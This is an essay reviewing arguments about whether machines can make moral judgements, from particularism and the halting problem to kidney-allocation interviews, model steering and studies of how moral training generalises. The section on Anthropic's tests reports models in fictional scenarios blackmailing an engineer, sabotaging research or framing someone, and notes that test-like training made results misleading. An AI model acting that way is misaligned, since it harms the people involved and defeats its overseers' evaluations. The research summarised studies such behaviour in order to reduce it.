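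Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that moral reasoning needs no principles at all, a view called particularism. He argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another. The pleasure people would get from an outing is a reason to arrange it, but the pleasure a crowd would get from watching a hanging is a reason not to hold it in public. Similarly, if I borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it, but that reason disappears if I learn that you stole the book from a library.

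In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied uncodifiability to autonomous weapons. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No finite list of rules captures good moral judgement.
2. So anyone who judges well needs some further ability, such as seeing certain facts as moral reasons or imagining how things look to others.
3. A machine can only follow the rules in its program.
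4. So a machine lacks this further ability.
5. So no machine can match good human moral judgement.

Their second argument, in case the first fails, was that even a machine that always reached the right verdict would not act for the right reasons. That may be a good objection to letting machines kill people, but it does not show that a machine's verdicts would be wrong.

### Replies in defence of principles

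The simplest reply is to write better rules. Whenever a critic describes an exception, the designer can add it to the rule. For example, "Return what you borrow to its rightful owner" covers the case of the stolen book.

McDowell would expect exceptions to keep arising. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) recall a standard example from legal theory: a rule bans vehicles from a park, but an ambulance needs to reach an injured person inside. They also imagine a rescue robot that must not let anyone injure a human being. The robot intervenes when it sees a bystander cutting open a victim's throat to help him breathe. A designer could quickly fix both rules, but only after thinking of these cases.

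In 1930, W. D. Ross proposed less ambitious principles, which identify what counts for or against an act but do not determine what to do overall. For example, a promise always gives some reason to keep it, even when saving a life matters more. Ross thought there was no formula for weighing such reasons.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that Dancy's examples are compatible with a finite code. For example, a code could include the rule "pleasure counts in favour of an act, unless it is pleasure in somebody's suffering, in which case it counts against". This rule fits in one sentence, even though it makes the effect of pleasure depend on context. So the fact that reasons vary with context does not show that rules cannot describe how they vary.

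Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised a different problem for particularists in 2000. Children learn words such as "fair" and "cruel" from a limited number of examples, and then apply them to new cases in ways that other people mostly accept. If the examples had no pattern in common, nothing would explain this agreement. Dancy can answer that people may recognise a pattern without being able to state it, as they recognise a face. That is a good answer for a particularist, but it makes moral machines harder to rule out, because engineers build neural networks to pick up patterns that nobody can state.

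McDowell is probably right about any code short enough for people to write and use, but none of these arguments shows that every finite code must fail.

### Can machines only follow rules?

The argument against moral judgement by machines combines three easily confused claims: that morality cannot be reduced to a finite set of rules, that machines can only follow rules, and that machines lack the understanding that judgement needs. Someone can accept any of these and reject the others. Morality might have finite rules that machines cannot apply because they lack the understanding to recognise cruelty. Or it might have no such rules, and a machine that learned from examples might still judge as well as a person who learned the same way.

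Every program is a finite list of instructions, so in one sense machines can only follow rules. But the instructions in a neural network are for multiplying certain numbers, adding up the results and passing them on. McDowell denies that people could write virtue down as a different kind of rule, one about things like promises, need or desert. He does not deny that a virtuous person's brain cells obey the laws of chemistry. If a person can have good judgement while their brain cells obey those laws, then following arithmetical instructions does not rule out good judgement in a machine. The inference from uncodifiability therefore fails for trained models, because "rules" means moral rules in the premise about morality and arithmetical instructions in the premise about machines.

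Dancy suggested in 1999 that neural networks might learn morality in the way particularists describe. Graff mentions an early test by Marcello Guarini, who in 2006 trained a network on 60 students' intuitions about a set of moral examples, and the network extended those intuitions to new examples with some accuracy. Today's language models learn from far more text. Some developers also give them written principles, but these are in ordinary language, and a model told to "be fair" still has to work out what fairness requires in each case.

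### A shared form of life

The claim about understanding is harder to dismiss. Graff argues that moral competence requires "moral sensitivity", the practical skill of noticing which features of a situation matter and how. People with this skill often see what to do without reasoning it out, just as we recognise a friend without comparing facial features. Graff thinks that neither of the main ways of building a moral machine can fully reproduce this skill.

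Machines that follow written rules are too rigid. Suppose a care robot reminds an elderly man to take his medicine and he refuses. A rule might require the robot to alert his family if missing the medicine raises his risk of a fatal illness. But the right choice depends on whether he is thinking clearly and whether his family is caring or overbearing. The designer could write "alert the family if they are appropriately concerned", but would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show through how often they visit, what they say and their tone. Adding a rule to correct one mistake would not improve the robot's judgement in general.

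Machines that learn from examples have a problem that Ludwig Wittgenstein described. Any finite set of examples fits indefinitely many rules. A pupil who has learned to count in twos might continue after 1,000 with 1,004 and 1,008, and insist that he is doing the same as before. People rarely do this, because they share a biology and an upbringing that lead them to find the same things similar. Wittgenstein called this shared background a form of life. A machine without it may generalise in bizarre ways. If the elderly man must avoid gluten, the robot might learn to stop him buying anything shaped like bread, even after a shop starts selling gluten-free loaves. Image classifiers have made comparable mistakes. One network labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for people to notice.

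People make moral mistakes too, but Graff points out that we can correct them by explaining what went wrong, speaking sharply or asking how they would feel in the victim's place. Their response gives us some evidence that they have understood. Graff says we can correct a network only by adding examples and retraining it, without knowing whether it has understood.

This contrast was already weakening when Graff published it in February 2024. If someone tells a language model that the problem with bread is the gluten, it will usually work out that gluten-free bread is an exception. These models have also learned from an enormous record of how people apologise, complain, joke and forgive. It is debatable whether that amounts to sharing a form of life, since a model has never been hungry or humiliated. "I see your point" is also weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a child,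 because engineers trained the model to give agreeable answers.

Graff concedes that a learning machine could in principle do the right thing as often as a good person, but objects mainly that we could not know this beforehand. If that is the main objection, the dispute is largely about what evidence would justify trusting such a machine.

### The halting problem

Some authors have looked for a mathematical proof that machines cannot be moral. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, bases one on Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish running on a given input. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a checker existed, we could build a second program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs for ever if the result is "it stops" and stops if the result is "it runs for ever",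 so the checker would be wrong either way.

Passamonti imagines a drone that has learned to hit military targets, minimise harm to bystanders and respect international law. While it is on its way to destroy enemy aircraft at a base, civilians gather there, apparently as human shields, and the drone has to reconsider. If its calculation never ends, it will carry out its old plan and strike without having decided to. No "Moral Checking Machine" can guarantee that this won't happen, because that would require solving the halting problem. Passamonti concludes that machines which learn their morality from data cannot be moral agents, since a moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every situation. Passamonti writes that a human operator, by contrast, "would always decide on a new action".

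The conclusion does not follow. Turing's theorem rules out a single checker that can tell whether any program will stop. Engineers can still prove that a particular program stops, and often do. They can also add a timer that aborts the strike if the drone has not decided within two seconds. A standard trained network performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions for each output, whatever its weights are, so it stops even if, as Passamonti stresses, nobody can interpret what it has learned. The danger in the example comes from the designer's decision to make striking the default.

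The comparison with people is also unfair, because human operators sometimes freeze and nobody can prove that a given officer will decide in time. If moral agency required such proof, people would not be moral agents either.

Henry Rice published a related theorem in 1953 that is more relevant to safety. It implies that no general method can determine, for every program, whether its outputs will always meet a given standard, such as never recommending an unjust punishment. But a designer can write a program in a form that is easy to check. For example, it is simple to prove that a sentencing program never exceeds a fixed maximum, but much harder to prove that it never exceeds what an offender deserves, mainly because someone must first define what the offender deserves.

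Some moral questions may be undecidable. For example, no program could correctly judge every act if an act were right only when its endless chain of consequences never included a disaster. A person could do better only if human thought can solve problems that no computer can, and there is little evidence that it can.

### The cost of moral calculation

A problem that a computer can solve in principle may still take far too long. If a machine has ten options at each of 20 steps, it has 10²⁰ possible plans, and checking a billion of them per second would take more than 3,000 years. According to Szabo and Modgil's summary, Jakob Stenseke, who has studied the computational complexity of ethics, gives three reasons why consequentialism is hard to compute. The number of possible actions grows very rapidly, and predicting effects takes a lot of computation both when the facts are uncertain and when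 other agents are involved.

Szabo and Modgil propose to deal with this by letting context change how much weight a machine gives to each moral theory. In their example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a large stock of insulin. The robot has a rule to help people in immediate danger, which favours the patient. It forecasts that the blockade will last, in which case the insulin would save more lives. But it has little time and a weak processor, and a fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade will probably end soon. Szabo and Modgil would therefore reduce the weight of the utilitarian score for saving the insulin, perhaps to a tenth, but not the weight of the utilitarian score for saving the patient.

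This can lead the robot to reject an option that every theory prefers. Suppose utilitarianism scores the insulin at 10 and the patient at 8, while the rule-based theory scores them at 2 and 1. Each theory starts with a weight of 0.5. Without the adjustment, the insulin wins by 6 to 4.5. With it, the insulin's score falls to 0.05 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, and the patient wins. Szabo and Modgil accept such results as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

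It seems better to put the doubt into the forecast. If there is a 30% chance that the blockade will last, the robot can count 30% of the lives that the insulin would then save, and both theories keep their full weight. Cutting a theory's weight also understates predicted harm. A disaster with a score of −10 would count as only −1 because the robot was unsure about it.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat limited computing power as a fact about every moral agent, human or artificial. An agent must choose how many people and relationships to represent separately, which they call breadth, and how many steps ahead to look, which they call depth. In a simple version of their model, the cost is

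cost = b × (1 + H),

where b is the number of people and relationships and H is the number of steps. With a budget of 1,000, an agent can follow 10 items for 99 steps or 100 items for only nine.

The paper's main example is a moderator on a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one user who connects them. The moderator can punish the extremists alone or punish the connector as well. Punishment causes resentment, which takes time to spread. The figures below are welfare scores, so higher (closer to zero) is better.

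| Steps considered | Punish extremists only | Punish connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator punishes the connector if it looks only two steps ahead, but not if it looks further. A moderator that saves effort by treating all three users as one group makes the same mistake however far ahead it looks, because it cannot punish the extremists without punishing the connector. Many people would object that the connector may have done nothing to deserve punishment, which the welfare scores don't take into account.

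Kanwal and colleagues suggest that ethical theories are different ways of saving computation. Rules remove options, while virtue replaces calculation with trained habits. A virtuous agent in their model does not look ahead at all, much like a neural network that answers immediately. This is a plausible account of why people use rules and habits, but it assumes that a fixed welfare function already gives the right answer and that theories differ in how they approximate it. Someone who believes in side constraints thinks that killing one person to save five is wrong even for an agent with unlimited time. McDowell would also reject the assumption that a formula for moral value exists.

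These results show that no finite agent can find the best option in every case. They give no reason to prefer people to machines, since people are finite too and often look only a step or two ahead. A good approximation may also be easy to find in ordinary cases, even if the worst cases require far more computation. Some moral considerations take almost no computation to apply, as when a lottery decides between two patients with equal claims.

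### How people choose who gets a kidney

Designers who want a machine to learn moral judgement from people often show volunteers many pairs of cases, record their choices and fit a simple formula to the results. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, tested this approach by asking people to explain their judgements. They interviewed 20 members of the American public for most of an hour each and asked them to imagine helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys.

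The participants first said which facts about patients should matter, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs. The descriptions gave years of life gained from a transplant, number of dependents, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and serious crimes. The interviewers tailored the first pair to each participant's priorities and took the other two from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers when they saw the same pair again. The participants split 14 to 6 on one of these two pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

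Many earlier projects modelled such choices with a linear formula, which multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds the results. Some participants described giving patients points, and most said that assigning weights resembled what they were doing, although they could say only which facts mattered more, not by how much. But half used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts in ways that a linear formula cannot represent. One cared whether a patient had children but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. A formula with fixed points per child would add as much for the second child as for the first. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, when they understood that patients on dialysis were at greater risk of dying.

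The weight participants gave one fact also depended on other facts. Two participants considered a patient's children only if the patient or the children were young. Another gave waiting time more weight in one pair of patients than in the other because the patients in that pair were more alike in other respects. One participant looked first at years of life gained, and considered dependents only if the two patients would gain a similar number of years.

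This last rule is easy to program, but it can rank patients in a circle. Suppose "close" means within three years, and there are three patients. Abby would gain 10 years and has two children, Ben would gain 12 and has one, and Carla would gain 14 and has none. Abby beats Ben and Ben beats Carla, because in each pair the years are close and the first patient has more children. But Carla beats Abby, because a difference of four years is not close. No formula that gives each patient a single score can reproduce these choices, and a hospital would not want one that did. So when a model fails to match people's choices, the choices may need correcting rather than the model.

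Nine interview participants would give a patient lower priority because of past misconduct, such as crimes or habits that damaged the kidneys. Others asked about smoking or drinking only to judge whether the patient would look after a new kidney. Two people could therefore make the same choices about heavy drinkers, one because they thought the drinkers deserved lower priority and the other because they expected the transplants to go worse. A model trained only on those choices would have no basis for choosing between these reasons when a patient had stopped drinking.

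Four participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said working hours should not matter, but noticed while comparing two patients that being able to work might indicate a better quality of life. Six were unsure of some decisions, and several said more information might change their decisions. Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers should let people deliberate before recording their preferences, and should build models in which both the method and the weights can differ from person to person.

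The study gives only modest support to the view that moral judgement can't be codified. Thresholds, exceptions and interactions are more complicated than a weighted sum, but a program can contain all of them. The participant who reconsidered working hours comes closer to what McDowell had in mind, because they saw a reason in the case that they hadn't seen in the general question. A sample of 20 people with three choices each is too small to show how often this happens, and people's explanations may not match what moved them.

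Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful for allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously with substantial human oversight. One hoped that a computer would spare people the guilt of choosing. Another was frightened by the thought of a decision made without empathy.

### Steering a language model by desert

Language models offer a way to apply moral ideas without fitting a formula. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes software that steers a model with a few sentences of instruction. The researchers tested it on questions about medical triage, in which staff decide whom to treat first. For "high moral desert", they told the model to favour patients who were hurt while helping others or who were not to blame for their injuries. For "low moral desert", they told it to decide by medical urgency and other facts unrelated to the patients' conduct.

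In one question, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. Mistral 7B, a small model, chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries when it had no special instructions. When instructed to reward desert, it chose the other person, citing his greater "moral merit".

Ravichandran and colleagues measured how often each model chose the answer matched to the requested value in the dataset. Unsteered models scored about 50%, as expected of a model that gives the same answer whether the target is high or low.

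| Steered model | Moral desert | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 83% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 83% |

These models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so their scores don't reliably indicate what steering can now achieve. The results do show that a designer can change how much desert counts without writing a rule for each kind of conduct. For example, the model treated chasing a thief as meritorious without being given a rule that said so.

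A high score shows only that a model followed the instruction, and following it may not have been right. Many doctors would say that the unsteered model treated the correct patient. The dataset also defines fairness as treating people alike whatever their group, identity or past actions, so any use of desert is unfair by definition. But on Broome's account, past actions can affect what fairness requires, as when one partner has done more of the work. Ravichandran and colleagues steered each model by one value at a time, so they did not address what to do when two values conflict.

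### Does moral training carry over?

A model that behaves well on familiar cases may still generalise wrongly, as Graff feared. The AI company Anthropic tested this with its Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained copies of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different material and measured how often each misbehaved in fictional situations. In these situations, a model could advance its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime.

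| Training material | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more discussion of ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Showing the model the right behaviour helped little, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding reasons helped much more. The advice was the most efficient material, doing as well as the larger set of examples with about a twenty-eighth as much text, although it never showed an AI facing temptation itself. The most important step in preparing it was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step the rate was 19%.

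Training on situations like the test also made the test results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

These results weaken Graff's claim that engineers can only add more labelled examples. A good explanation can teach a model more than a demonstration can, as with a child. The results also fit Wittgenstein's point that examples alone leave open how to continue. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the models' intended values before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models then trained on identical examples could learn different values, depending on which documents they had read first. The documents helped determine how the models continued from the examples, a role Wittgenstein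 gave to a shared background.

However, the tests by Kutasov and colleagues concern blackmail and sabotage, which almost everyone condemns. They don't show whether a model would sensibly weigh one patient's need against another's past conduct. Lindsey (2026) describes less encouraging results from later work at the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reporting that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This makes it harder to check whether the reasons a model gives for a decision are the ones that produced it.

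In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how well different moral theories generalise when used to train a language model. They began with a version of Mistral 7B that would help with almost anything and gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time. They then wrote four "constitutions", based on consequentialism, Kantian duties, virtue, and the idea that an AI should serve human authority. For each constitution, another model rewrote answers to harmful requests to follow it. The researchers trained some copies of Mistral on 500 of these answers covering many kinds of harm, and others on 500 about only harassment or only illegal acts.

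Even the narrow training carried over. The worst of the narrowly trained copies gave unsafe answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original. But the ranking of the theories changed with the training. With broad training, the virtue model was the safest, and the consequentialist and duty-based models were about equal. With training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model was clearly the safest. On misinformation, all three did about equally well after broad training, but the consequentialist model did worse than the other two after narrow training. A designer who picks a theory because it does best on familiar cases may pick the wrong one for unfamiliar cases.

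The copies also picked up the theories themselves. Del Pinal and colleagues asked them whether they agreed with 360 statements, such as one about following moral rules even when breaking them would do less harm. Models with consequentialist training leaned towards utilitarian answers and those with duty-based training leaned the other way, although all had been trained on refusals of the same kinds of harmful request. The model trained to serve human authority matched its intended character less closely. Two systems can therefore agree that nobody should help a burglar and still disagree about whether to sacrifice one patient for five. However, a model that agrees with a statement may not act on it, and the researchers used only one small model.

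### Where discretion matters

Graff accepts that rules may be good enough for some moral machines, where designers can list nearly every relevant feature and say exactly how each one counts. This is more likely in public decisions than in private ones, because an official should usually ignore the personal ties that make friendships hard to codify. Graff's example is triage after a disaster, for which many countries already use checklists or decision trees, partly because people do not want their treatment to depend on the moral views of whichever nurse they meet.

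Other public decisions need more discretion. Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay the money. Most had made innocent mistakes on their forms. Several politicians and journalists blamed the false accusations partly on officials having to rely on general checklists and algorithms, with too little freedom to consider individual cases. Whether parents deserve a penalty depends on whether they meant to deceive, which officials can't reliably determine from a checklist.

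A language model could at least read a parent's letter explaining what happened, which a checklist cannot do. Before relying on the model, the tax office would need to test it on letters unlike those in its training data, including letters from people who write badly or speak little Dutch. The office would also need officials with the authority to overrule the model when a parent points out something it missed.
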